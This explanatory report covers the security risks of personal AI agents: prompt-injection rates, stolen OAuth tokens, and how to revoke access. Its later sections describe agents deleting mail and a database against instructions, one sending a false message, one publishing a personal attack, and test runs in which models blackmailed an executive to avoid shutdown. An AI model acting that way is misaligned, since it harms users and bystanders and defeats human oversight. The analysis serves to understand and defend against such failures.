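AI companies now publish success rates for prompt injection in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI separates direct attacks, in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, from indirect ones, in which the instructions arrive through a tool, as with a stranger's email. Indirect attacks succeed much more often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports success rates of about 0.05% for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.77% for indirect ones. For GPT-6 Sol, Cross reports 99.99% resistance to direct attacks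 and 97.13% to indirect ones, which means that 0.01% and 2.87% succeeded.

| Model | Date | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | October 2026 | Average per attempt | 2.87% |

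The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the rate for Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Because the tests used different tasks and attacks of different strength, readers can't use the table to rank Claude against GPT, or even to conclude that Opus 4.6 was weaker than its predecessor.

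There is good evidence of progress, though. The July figure comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.8 scored 5.5% on the same test, run by the security company Gray Swan, and that attacks on browser agents using Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside test of indirect injection. Anthropic's system card for the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also has a section on the subject. The summer's figures are therefore already out of date for Anthropic's best models.

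Zero successes in 129 scenarios is an excellent result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything attackers might try, it would be statistically compatible with a true success rate as high as 2.3%. They aren't a random sample, and real attackers will look for whatever the test left out. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark built on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor has reason to look for hard cases because it sells protection against such attacks, but attackers have reason to look for them too.

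The published rates can also make everyday use look more dangerous than it is. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against attacks from GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find weaknesses, whereas most emails contain no attack. TechRepublic points out that the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a real breach.

### Why a low rate still matters

An attacker can easily try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87%, this is 25% after ten attempts, 58% after thirty and 95% after a hundred, so someone who sent the agent one new attack a day would probably succeed within a month.

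Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula overstates the danger when there are many of them. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a single attempt. From that rate, the formula predicts a 38% chance of success after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Attacks seem to fail nearly every time on some tasks and succeed quickly on others, so each additional attempt helps the attacker less. Even so, a hundred attempts were more likely than not to produce at least one success.

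Attackers can also send one message to many people instead of repeatedly targeting one person. If an email that fools one agent in a thousand were sent to 100,000 people with connected mailboxes, it would compromise 100 of them on average. That average is the same whether or not the attempts are independent, but the worst case is more severe if they aren't. Millions of agents run on the same few models, so a message that fools one agent may fool a great many others before the company notices.

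Willison makes a related objection to products that promise to catch 95% of attacks, since in web security 95% is a failing grade. The best models now do better than that, and many people fall for phishing too. But a person reads a few suspicious emails a week and can ask a colleague about an odd one, whereas an agent may read every message as it arrives, with permission to act on it. VentureBeat also quotes Willison's objection that it is unfair to ask users who aren't programmers to watch for suspicious behaviour by the agent. The research on approval prompts suggests that most of them would miss it.

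## Where access is stored, and how it is stolen or withdrawn

An attacker who copies an agent's token doesn't need the model, which might refuse to act if the attacker tried to deceive the agent instead. How hard the token is to steal depends largely on where the agent's software stores it.

### Who can read a stored token

OpenClaw keeps its credentials in files on the computer where it runs. It works at night, when nobody is there to type a password, so its software must be able to read those files without one. Other programs on the same computer can usually read them too, so an infostealer or an add-on can copy them, as the ClawHub weather skill did with OpenClaw's settings file. If the agent itself can open the files, a message may persuade it to reveal the credentials, as one agent did in Okta's tests when it gave away a Gmail refresh token. Disk encryption protects the files if a laptop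 is stolen while switched off, but not from programs that run while the user is logged in. Backups may also hold copies the user has forgotten.

With a cloud agent, the tokens are stored on the provider's servers, out of reach of malware on the user's laptop. OpenAI says that, for business customers, it restricts and logs access to the keys that decrypt stored tokens. Some customers can also keep the master keys themselves and make their stored data unreadable by withdrawing those keys. This kind of encryption works well against a thief who copies the database, but much less well against one who takes over the software that uses the tokens, because that software has to keep decrypting them. Muse's cloud also stores passwords that users have typed into its browser, and no scope limits what a thief can do with a stolen password.

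A start-up's agent usually works the same way, but the company has a few engineers instead of a security department. It may store the tokens in its own database or with another company that it pays to manage connections. The people who run those systems can often read the tokens, and a customer is unlikely to find out who those people are. Instinct, an invite-only assistant that drew a lot of attention in August 2026, can connect to email, messages, calendars, location and the user's screen. Captain Compliance points out that an agent that fetches a one-time code from Gmail to finish a booking can also read everything else in the inbox. A thief with the same token could also fetch codes and use them to get into other accounts.

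### OpenClaw control panels on the open internet

The owner of an OpenClaw agent can manage it through a control panel, a web page served by the computer the agent runs on. In early 2026, some owners left this page reachable from the internet. Jamieson O'Reilly, a penetration tester who founded the security company DVULN, examined what a stranger could get from a misconfigured panel. Krebs on Security (2026) reported the findings in March.

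The panel exposed the agent's complete configuration file, with every credential it used, including the secrets behind its OAuth connections. It also exposed the full conversation history from every connected chat service, potentially months of private messages and attachments. An intruder could message the owner's contacts as the owner, or download data through the agent's existing connections in a way that looked like normal traffic.

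The intruder could hide messages from the owner or change the agent's replies before they appeared, so an owner who asked the agent whether anything was wrong might get an answer the intruder had written.

O'Reilly found hundreds of exposed servers in what Krebs calls a cursory search. That is good evidence that the mistake was common, but a poor estimate of the number of victims. An exposed panel may still require a password, and some of the servers were probably test installations with nothing valuable connected. But a quick search misses servers, and more people were installing OpenClaw every day. Intruders could have entered anywhere from a handful of panels to more than O'Reilly found.

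### Many customers' tokens in one company

In August 2025, thieves used tokens stolen from Salesloft, a company that sells software to sales teams, to take data from hundreds of other companies. Salesloft owned Drift, an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Drift held OAuth tokens for its customers' accounts at other services, especially Salesforce, where many businesses keep their customer records.

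Salesloft said an investigation found that the attackers had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. Google's threat researchers found that the attackers used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large amounts of data from many Salesforce customers. Google said more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

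The attackers' requests appeared to Salesforce to come from an app that the customers had approved, so the attackers didn't need any customer's password or login code. They didn't have to fool Drift's language model either. They also searched the exported records for more credentials, which people often paste into support requests. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen material. It replaced them all, though it had seen no sign that anyone had used them.

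Okta was a Drift customer too, but its Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses, so the stolen token didn't work. This defence suits a business whose apps connect from a few known addresses. Personal Gmail accounts have nothing similar.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens at once. Google then found that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of business accounts. A company that learns of one stolen token therefore has to assume that the thief took the others stored with it.

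Tokens may be safer with a provider than on people's home computers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people use an agent. If each home computer has a 1% chance of losing its tokens in a given year, about 10,000 people lose them every year. If one provider holds all the tokens and has a 0.1% chance of losing them, the average is 1,000 people a year, so each user's risk is a tenth as high. But in most years nobody would lose anything, and in a year when the provider was broken into, all million users would lose their tokens at once. The provider is also a far more attractive target than a home computer, so its chance of a break-in may rise above 0.1% as it grows.

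Muse concentrates access in the same way. Just before launching Muse, Meta fixed a flaw that could have let a user reach sensitive internal company databases, according to Koebler's *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (2026).

### Ending the agent's access

A user who wants to disconnect an agent from Gmail can start with the "disconnect" button in the agent's own settings. The agent's software should then delete its refresh token and ask Google to cancel it. OpenAI says that the token is typically revoked and deleted when an app is switched off or the user is deleted. But a careless developer's button might only hide the connection and leave a working token in a database.

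To avoid relying on the developer, the user can also remove the agent from the list of connected apps in their Google account. Google then cancels the refresh token, so the agent's software can't get new access tokens. At some services, an access token that was already issued may keep working until it expires. Deleting the agent's app from a phone or computer usually doesn't cancel its tokens, so any remaining copies still work.

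The user has to withdraw browser access separately, by signing out of all sessions on each website the agent used and changing any password that the agent's maker has stored. If the agent could also control a computer, the user has to switch that off in the computer's settings.

Employers can't withdraw access they don't know about. An employee might connect a work file store to a personal ChatGPT account and keep the connection after leaving. If a company claims its email domain with OpenAI, ChatGPT rejects attempts to connect the company's accounts from outside its approved workspaces.

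### What stays behind

None of these steps removes data that the agent has already fetched. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor of information at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that there is "no taking back" what an agent has seen. For example, Bagheri said that an agent with access to a credit card account would take in its entire transaction history within seconds.

Bagheri's description is true of some designs and too pessimistic about others. ChatGPT's ordinary apps look things up when a task needs them and don't build a permanent index of the account. A user who connects a mailbox and asks about one invoice has probably exposed only a few messages by the time they disconnect. OpenAI's sync apps, which businesses use for file stores, work more as Bagheri describes. They copy all the content they are allowed to access into a search index and update it every hour. The index drops a file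 when someone deletes the original or the user loses permission to see it, so withdrawing permission may take up to an hour to take effect.

Even a live lookup leaves traces, because the retrieved text becomes part of a conversation that the provider stores. Deleting everything means going through several kinds of copy:

| Where the data may remain | How to remove it |
|---|---|
| Conversations that quote emails or files | Delete the conversations, or wait until the retention period ends |
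| A search index of the account | Have the provider or an administrator purge it |
| The agent's memory and working files | Delete them separately |
| MCP servers and other outside services | Ask whoever runs each one |
| Emails, posts and shared pages the agent has sent out | Ask the recipients or the hosting site, with no guarantee |

A user can stop a dot from sharing memory with the rest of ChatGPT, but Sataua reports that this doesn't automatically delete information the dot has already received. Users can ask OpenAI to delete their personal data, and European privacy law gives people the right to ask this of any company, with some exceptions. Providers may keep backups for some time after deleting the data. Deletion also doesn't undo any model training a company has already done with the data.

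### The Instinct email summary

In August 2026, a tester named Claire Vo disconnected Instinct's AI assistant from her Google account, but several hours later it sent her a summary of her inbox. When she asked about this, the assistant told her it had stored her emails in plain text for later searches. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) collects this and other testers' complaints.

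The summary could have come entirely from emails that Instinct copied before Vo disconnected Gmail, which is how The AI Downside interprets it, so it doesn't prove that Instinct still had access. A summary that included an email from after the disconnection would be much stronger evidence. The assistant's explanation is also weak evidence, because a language model can be wrong about how the software around it works. "Plain text" might mean that the emails were unencrypted, or only that Instinct kept them in a searchable form. Still, disconnecting Gmail didn't do what Vo expected, because Instinct could still summarize her emails.

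Another tester, Peter Yang, said that Instinct wouldn't delete his Gmail records until the company added a deletion tool, which it did after the public complaints. A third, the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton, disconnected her email after Instinct, without asking her, sent a harmless message that no deletion tool can recall.

Instinct told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking the security concerns seriously, according to Captain Compliance. That statement does not explain what happened in Vo's case. Instinct revised its *Privacy Policy* (2026) on 26 August, two days after TechCrunch reported the complaints. The policy allows the company to use the information it collects to develop and improve its services, but bars it from selling that information.

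Instinct's terms may matter more in the long run. The AI Downside reports that they give the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to store and modify users' material and to train its models on it. SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* also describes the licence as broad and perpetual. Removing Instinct from a Google account cancels its token but not the licence. Privacy law may still require the company to delete personal data.

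### The exposed Muse conversations

In October 2026, Muse was reported to be leaking private conversations. The reports were about pages that users had chosen to share. A Muse user could create a link to a conversation, and anyone with the link could read the conversation without logging in. Each link contained a long random string, which should have made it impossible to guess.

Muse put that string and a descriptive title in the hostname, the part of a web address that identifies a server. Computers look up hostnames through the Domain Name System (DNS), and some companies record these lookups and sell access to the records. Opening a shared page could therefore put the details needed to reconstruct its link in a database that strangers could search. Researchers at the security company Claroc searched one such database and found more than 6,800 Muse addresses.

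TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) reports that Claroc opened only a few hundred of the pages and that most were unremarkable. Some contained material that their authors had probably meant for a few people, such as a small-business owner's loan application, a revenue review marked for a chief executive, and a property investor's mortgage details. Claroc didn't contact the users, so it couldn't confirm what they had intended. It found no evidence of misuse but couldn't rule out that someone else had discovered the links.

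Wilkins' headline, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (2026), goes somewhat further than the evidence. Nobody is known to have stolen a token or entered a connected account, and the finding didn't include conversations that users never shared. Meta still made a design mistake. People who share an unlisted link reasonably expect that only the recipients will find it, and Zuckerberg had promoted Muse as "built from the ground up for privacy and security."

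Claroc told Meta about the problem on 8 October and published its findings on 18 October. Meta suspended sharing two days later. Claroc then tried 40 pages that had previously been open, and none loaded, according to Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026). Meta can't delete the addresses and titles that remain in other companies' records, and a title alone can reveal what a conversation was about.

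### What to revoke first after a suspected theft

The order matters because some accounts can be used to reopen others, and because a thief who still controls the computer can steal each new password as the user types it. If a provider announces that it has lost tokens, and nothing suggests a problem with the user's own devices, the user can go straight to removing that provider's app from every connected account. If money is already leaving an account, calling the bank comes first. Otherwise, a sensible order is:

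1. **Stop the agent and isolate the computer.** Pause a cloud agent from its settings. If the agent runs at home, or malware is a possibility, take that computer offline and do everything else from another device. Check later for agents that nobody meant to install. In early 2026, attackers tampered with an update to the coding assistant Cline and put OpenClaw on thousands of computers without their owners' consent, according to Krebs on Security.
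2. **Secure the main email account.** Remove the agent and any unfamiliar program from its connected apps, change the password and sign out all devices. Then check the recovery address, phone number and passkeys, and look for forwarding rules, since a thief may have added one to keep receiving mail. Email comes early because most other services send their password resets there.
3. **Block payments.** Freeze any card or wallet the agent could use, and look through recent transactions.
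4. **Secure the agent's own account and the chat account that controls it.** Someone who can still give the agent orders can use whatever remains connected.
5. **Cancel the remaining access.** This includes files, calendars, social media and work accounts, as well as any passwords saved in the agent's browser. On a home installation, it also includes every key in the agent's configuration files. A work account calls for an immediate message to the employer, whose administrator may be able to cancel access faster.
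6. **Find out what happened.** Look at sent mail, deleted items, shared files and each service's login records. Don't rely on the agent's own account of events, and warn contacts who may have received false messages.
7. **Delete the data the agent holds.** This comes last because the agent's history may be the best record of what the thief read or sent. Save a copy before deleting it.

Anyone who reconnects the agent afterwards should use a new grant, a computer known to be clean, and only the scopes the next task needs.

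## Agents that go beyond what their users asked

An agent can do serious damage with access its user granted, even when no attacker is involved. The best-known cases of this overreach come from 2026. To see what went wrong in each, it helps to separate the access the user granted, what the user asked for and what the agent did.

### The keyboard sale

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, tried Muse in late September. According to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, he asked it to manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for one day. Muse had access to his Marketplace profile, where he had entered his pickup address.

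Muse negotiated the sale of a computer keyboard, accepted a low offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and agreed on a pickup. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse replied "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb wasn't there and didn't know about the visit until Muse told him afterwards.

The dispute is about whether Robb had already permitted this. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs replied publicly that he had contacted Robb to investigate, and that Meta had looked into similar reports before and consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out that neither Singleton's reply nor Robb's screenshots settled the case.

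Three weeks later, Robb had learned that the disclosure resulted from "always allow" permissions he granted when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, as Grantham-Philips (2026) reported in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before giving out his address or accepting an offer. This partial explanation is Robb's account, not a published finding by Meta, but it is consistent with what Singleton said about earlier reports.

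If Robb is right, Muse acted within its permissions when it shared the address. Sellers normally give buyers a pickup address, and a friend handling the sale would have done so too, but only after asking when Robb would be home. "Always allow" approves a whole category of actions in advance, including ones at times and in circumstances the user never imagined. Robb understood the permission more narrowly than Muse's software applied it.

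Permission to send messages doesn't make a false one acceptable, though, and "Yep, I'm here!" was false. Muse also seems to have told a buyer interested in another item that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum. Meta acknowledged that error without explaining it. Robb's one-day experiment therefore included an action he had probably authorised without realising it and at least one that went against his instructions.

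### Bank balances in a company Slack

Shane Mac, the chief executive of a technology company, had a personal finance agent that posted his bank balances and spending to the company's Slack. *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack* (Ancell, 2026) attributes the leak to his agents sharing one cloud computer.

Grok Bot, which launched in beta in August, lets a user create several agents, called bots, for different jobs. The bots share a computer, which xAI advertises as a feature because it lets work continue in the background. *Work with Grok Bot*, Cursor's documentation for the product, says that all of a user's bots share the same browser sessions, files and command-line credentials, and that every connected app is available to every bot. Each bot has its own screen, but the screens are "not security boundaries". Deleting a bot can leave its sign-ins on the computer.

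A user who connects a bank for one bot and Slack for another has therefore given both bots access to both accounts. Someone with five bots that each need a different app probably has five pairings in mind, but the software allows 25. Each connection may be sensible by itself, but a combination that nobody chose can cause harm, such as one bot being able to read a bank account and post to a workplace Slack.

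Ancell writes that Mac "should've read the fine print". That is partly fair, because the documentation tells users not to put a credential on the computer if another of their bots shouldn't use it. But the product's design encourages Mac's mistake. The same page describes a bot as a "teammate" with a name, a job and its own conversation, and suggests roles such as Expense Manager. Most people would expect two teammates to have separate credentials.

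The agent's mistake was where it posted the summary. A finance agent is supposed to summarize balances and spending, and the same text would have been harmless in a private chat with Mac. A safeguard that looks only for dangerous-looking actions could easily miss this mistake, because agents routinely post summaries to Slack. To catch it, a person or a program has to check who will see the message.

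In a similar incident at Meta, an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without approval. The Information reported that this led to sensitive company and user data being exposed to unauthorised employees. Meta confirmed the incident but said that "no user data was mishandled".

### Summer Yue's inbox

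In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She also told it "don't action until I tell you to," according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway.

Yue published screenshots of what followed. Willison (2026) describes one in which the agent announces a "nuclear option", which was to move everything older than 15 February to the bin except messages on a list to keep. Meanwhile, Yue was asking it what was going on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini running the agent and shut down its processes. If the agent only moved messages to the bin, she could probably recover most of them, since Gmail keeps binned mail for 30 days.

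There is little dispute that the agent had enough access to delete mail and that Yue had told it to wait. It is still uncertain why the agent didn't wait.

Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long session reaches that limit, the agent's software replaces the older text with a shorter summary. Yue had used the same workflow for weeks on a small test inbox, which apparently never reached the limit. Her real inbox did, and she said the summary left out her instruction.

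This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Yue's request had two parts, "suggest" and "wait", and an agent that had lost only the second would still have had no reason to delete anything. The summary may have garbled the whole task, or some other text may have prompted the agent to act. Yue had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files beforehand, but she said she might have missed one and hadn't figured that part out.

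Afterwards the agent apologised, said it had saved a rule to show its plan and get approval first, and promised it wouldn't happen again. A saved rule is a modest improvement because the software can load it into later sessions, but it's still a written instruction, like the one that had just failed. Robb also relied on an instruction when he told Muse not to agree to any more pickups without checking with him.

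### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction is text in the model's input, and it works only if the model goes on to produce output that complies with it. An enforced limit is part of the software or service that carries out the action, so it applies whatever the model writes. Most of what these users wanted could have taken either form:

| What the user wanted | As an instruction | As an enforced limit |
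|---|---|---|
| Delete no mail without approval | Asking the agent to wait | A read-only token, with which Gmail refuses any deletion |
| Sell nothing below a minimum price | Telling the agent the minimum | Software that blocks any lower offer before it reaches the buyer |
| Keep personal finances out of work channels | Giving the finance agent a narrow job description | A separate account for the finance agent, with no Slack connection |

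Yue's case is the clearest. She wanted suggestions, which an agent can make with read-only access. With a read-only token, the agent could not have deleted her mail even if it had lost, misread or never received her instruction, unless it could use a logged-in browser instead. She would have had to delete the messages herself or approve broader access later, but that is a small inconvenience compared with losing hundreds of emails.

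Instructions can fail even when the model still has them, because a written rule covers only what its author thought of and the model has to judge whether it applies to a new situation. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, describes how an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, a company that makes car rental software. When the founder, Jeremy Crane, asked why, the agent quoted a rule against destructive commands and said it had violated every principle it was given. But the quoted rule is about git, a tool for managing versions of code, and doesn't mention databases. A careful person would have understood the rule's purpose and applied it to databases too. Software agents do this inconsistently, so written rules don't reliably protect a company's records.

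The agent's confession, like the Instinct assistant's account of how it had stored emails, is weak evidence about the cause. When the user is angry and the rules are in the input, an agent can easily produce the explanation "I ignored my rules", whether or not it is true.

Supervision didn't save the database either. Crane was watching, but the deletion took nine seconds. Yue was also watching her agent and messaged it repeatedly. A "stop" sent through chat is just another instruction to the agent unless the surrounding software intercepts it. According to Grok Bot's documentation, a direct message can redirect a bot mid-task, but stopping the bot doesn't undo what it has already done.

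Successful tests are better evidence that an enforced limit will keep working than that an agent will keep following an instruction. Whether a model follows an instruction depends on everything else in its input, which changes when the inbox gets larger or the task takes longer. Yue's agent followed her instructions for weeks on the small inbox, which she said made her overconfident. Gmail, by contrast, blocks deletion under a read-only token however many messages are involved.

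There is still a good case for written instructions, because some wishes are hard to turn into software. Robb would have wanted Muse never to invite a stranger to his home while he was out. No permission scope can express that rule, and a program enforcing it would need to know where he was and recognise an invitation in any wording. Software could instead hold every message containing his address until he approves it, but this would also interrupt sales he is happy with. Users can also switch off an enforced check, as happened in Robb's case when "always allow" stopped Muse from asking his permission.

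Cursor's documentation advises users to back up safety boundaries with approvals and automatic review rules rather than rely on a bot's memory alone. Yet its example of a lasting rule is a chat message telling the bot never to send external messages without approval. A user who stops reading there may not realize that this is only a request, which the bot could fail to follow.

### People who never agreed to deal with an agent

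Unlike Robb, the buyer hadn't chosen to experiment with Muse and had no settings to adjust. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*, the buyer drove half an hour for the keyboard and left angry and without it. The two later made amends, but Robb pointed out that it could have gone far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable. Anyone else living at a seller's address faces the same risk, even if they have never heard of the agent.

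If each message an agent sent had carried a label, the buyer could have asked to hear from Robb before setting off. But a label wouldn't help people whose information an agent only reads. Rivera, the Georgia Tech researcher, told Grantham-Philips that an agent reading someone's inbox is "also reading what your friends and family sent you", though they never explicitly agreed to it. The person who connects the mailbox consents on behalf of everyone who has ever written to it. By default, Meta also uses people's interactions with Muse to train its models, so text that their friends wrote could end up in the training data.

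Sometimes the user disputes having consented. Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. Magazine, reported that Muse had monitored notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without his permission. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said the feature was "entirely opt-in" and required a user to switch on both Apple's Full Disk Access and a Messages connector. Aten said he had done neither. Both may be sincere, since people can forget a setting and software can have bugs. Either way, the people who messaged Aten had no say. On 2 October, after his report, Apple announced new controls for Mac software in response to agents gaining access without users' "full knowledge and understanding", though it didn't name Muse.

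These agents can also affect businesses. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The request led to what Axios calls the country's first known autonomous AI hack. His request was innocent, but access to his own accounts could not entitle the agent to break into someone else's system.

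### How often agents overreach

These cases show that overreach can happen without an attacker, but not how often it does. Robb makes content about technology, Mac runs a company, Yue directs safety research at Meta and Aten writes a column, so they all had an audience and a reason to publish. Someone with 50 followers whose agent sends an embarrassing email probably just apologises to the recipient without publicising it. But a keyboard sale that brings a stranger to the seller's door is also much more likely to be reported than one that goes smoothly.

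A few bad stories are also hard to interpret because Muse has so many users. If only one in 100,000 of its roughly 3 million early weekly users had a serious mishap in a given week, that would be about 30 people a week, more than enough to account for the known cases. The true rate could also be many times higher if most people never report what happened. Singleton said earlier reports turned out to be cases where Muse had followed instructions correctly, but that doesn't narrow down the rate, because he gave no numbers and Meta was judging its own product.

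Most systematic research on overreach doesn't measure how often current models do it. Yan's assistant was scripted, so the researcher chose how often it overreached. The 290 incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* are useful for finding causes, but they exclude tasks that went well, so they can't show how often agents overreach. Anthropic used its 52 real cases of Claude going too far to test an automated reviewer, not to measure how often such cases occur in ordinary tasks.

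To measure directly how often agents overreach, researchers would need a random sample of everyday tasks on real accounts, a full record of what the agent did, and the users' own judgement of which actions they had wanted. Users need to judge this themselves because one person may welcome an action that another considers overreach, as with the travel insurance in Yan's experiment. Companies such as Meta and OpenAI are best placed to do this, since they already hold records of what their agents do. They could report the number of unwanted actions per thousand tasks, with separate figures for actions that sent something to another person or couldn't be undone.

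## From account access to effects in the world

How much harm an agent can do depends on which accounts it can use together and how often it goes wrong. Real-world reach is the ability to affect people, money, organisations or physical things through those accounts. Even a single chat account gives an agent some reach, as when a buyer drove to Matt Robb's home for a keyboard.

### Why accounts matter more together

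Whoever controls a mailbox can often get into accounts that its owner never connected to any agent. *Agentic Email* (2026), a post on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, calls email "the nerve center of my life" and points out that many password resets go through it. Gmail's consent screen doesn't mention the shops, social networks and utilities that will send a reset link to the user's address, and their number grows whenever the user signs up for something new.

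An agent with access to someone's messaging or social media account benefits from that person's reputation. People do a colleague small favours or take a seller's word because they recognise the name, and they extend the same trust to an agent writing under it. An agent with access to a payment account can buy goods and pay people to do work, so it can affect physical things without a robot.

Each of these accounts is fairly limited by itself, but an agent with both a mailbox and a wallet can answer a supplier's questions and pay the invoice, which is why people connect both. The combination also weakens some ordinary safeguards. If the bank emails the customer about an unusual payment, whoever controls the agent may also control whether the customer sees the warning. Other safeguards, such as a passkey on a device the agent can't use or a spending limit at the bank, work the same however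 many accounts the agent has.

Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies AI and security at Georgetown University, says in Goldman's *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (2026) that more access makes these agents both more interesting and more dangerous. OpenClaw chooses when to use its skills and how to chain them together, so a small permission mistake can have much worse consequences. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, writes in its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* that the potential damage "scales directly with the level of trust and permissions" the user has granted. If anything, this understates the problem, because access to a wallet is more useful to an intruder who also has access to the mailbox.

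### Who might use that reach

Three kinds of actor could use an agent's reach against its user or other people, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

| Who | What has happened | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal who has taken over an agent or its tokens | Thefts of business records with Drift's tokens, and takeovers of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant | Large-scale theft from individuals through their own agents |
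| A provider or one of its employees | No public case involving connected agents | Deliberate misuse of customers' connected accounts |
| An AI system pursuing aims its user didn't set | Attacks on outside systems during tests, and probably the attack on Scott Shambaugh | A model using many people's accounts for a lasting goal of its own |

Criminals are the best-documented danger, but most of the evidence about personal agents still comes from researchers' demonstrations. In February 2026, *Agentic Email* noted no reports of major security failures from email agents, but warned that this could create a false sense of security. The Instagram takeovers three months later used an agent that belonged to Meta, not to the victims. There may be few known cases partly because fake assistants and password-stealing malware already work well enough for criminals.

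Insiders have misused their access to users' accounts before. In 2022, a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, after prosecutors said he had looked up the private details of the kingdom's critics. A social network's employee can see what people do on that network, but someone with similar access at an agent provider might be able to open customers' accounts at dozens of other companies. The lack of known cases at agent providers is therefore only mildly reassuring.

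### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In the best-known case of an agent harming someone who had never dealt with its owner, the agent used no stolen or borrowed accounts. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, he rejected a code change from an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun. A post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally then appeared on the agent's blog. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code.

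The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about it. The operator supervised it with replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post beforehand, and said the only guidance after the backlash was "you should act more professional". The agent kept running for six days after the post appeared, and the operator didn't explain why.

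Outsiders can't verify the operator's version of events because the operator has released no logs beyond the agent's public activity. The operator also has an obvious reason to play down their own part. In one clause of the statement, the operator literally writes that they did tell the agent how to respond, but they probably left out a "not".

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. The low figure for a human author is well supported, because the code change, the attack and a later apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the long posts came too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. But the speed does not show whether the operator directed the agent, since a one-line order would have produced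 the same pattern of activity. The split between the first two possibilities therefore depends more on what the operator said and on guesses about motive.

The agent's configuration file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to back down when it was right, to support free speech, and not to be an asshole. The agent may have written some of these lines itself, since OpenClaw lets agents edit the file. Shambaugh finds the file remarkably tame, with none of the elaborate tricks people normally use to get around a model's safeguards.

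The operator protected their own mail and files by giving the agent separate accounts. This did not protect Shambaugh, because an agent needs only a website and a GitHub account to defame someone.

### From simulated email to real systems

Before there were many real cases, the main evidence about models misusing accounts came from simulations. In June 2025, Anthropic published tests in which 16 models from several companies handled email at fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other options, and it knew of no such behaviour in real use. In a follow-up, Claude blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, and in under 7% of the runs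 where it said it was being tested.

Those models are several generations old, so we can infer little from the percentages about the agents people use today. More recent evidence comes from tests of models' hacking skills in which the models reached real systems.

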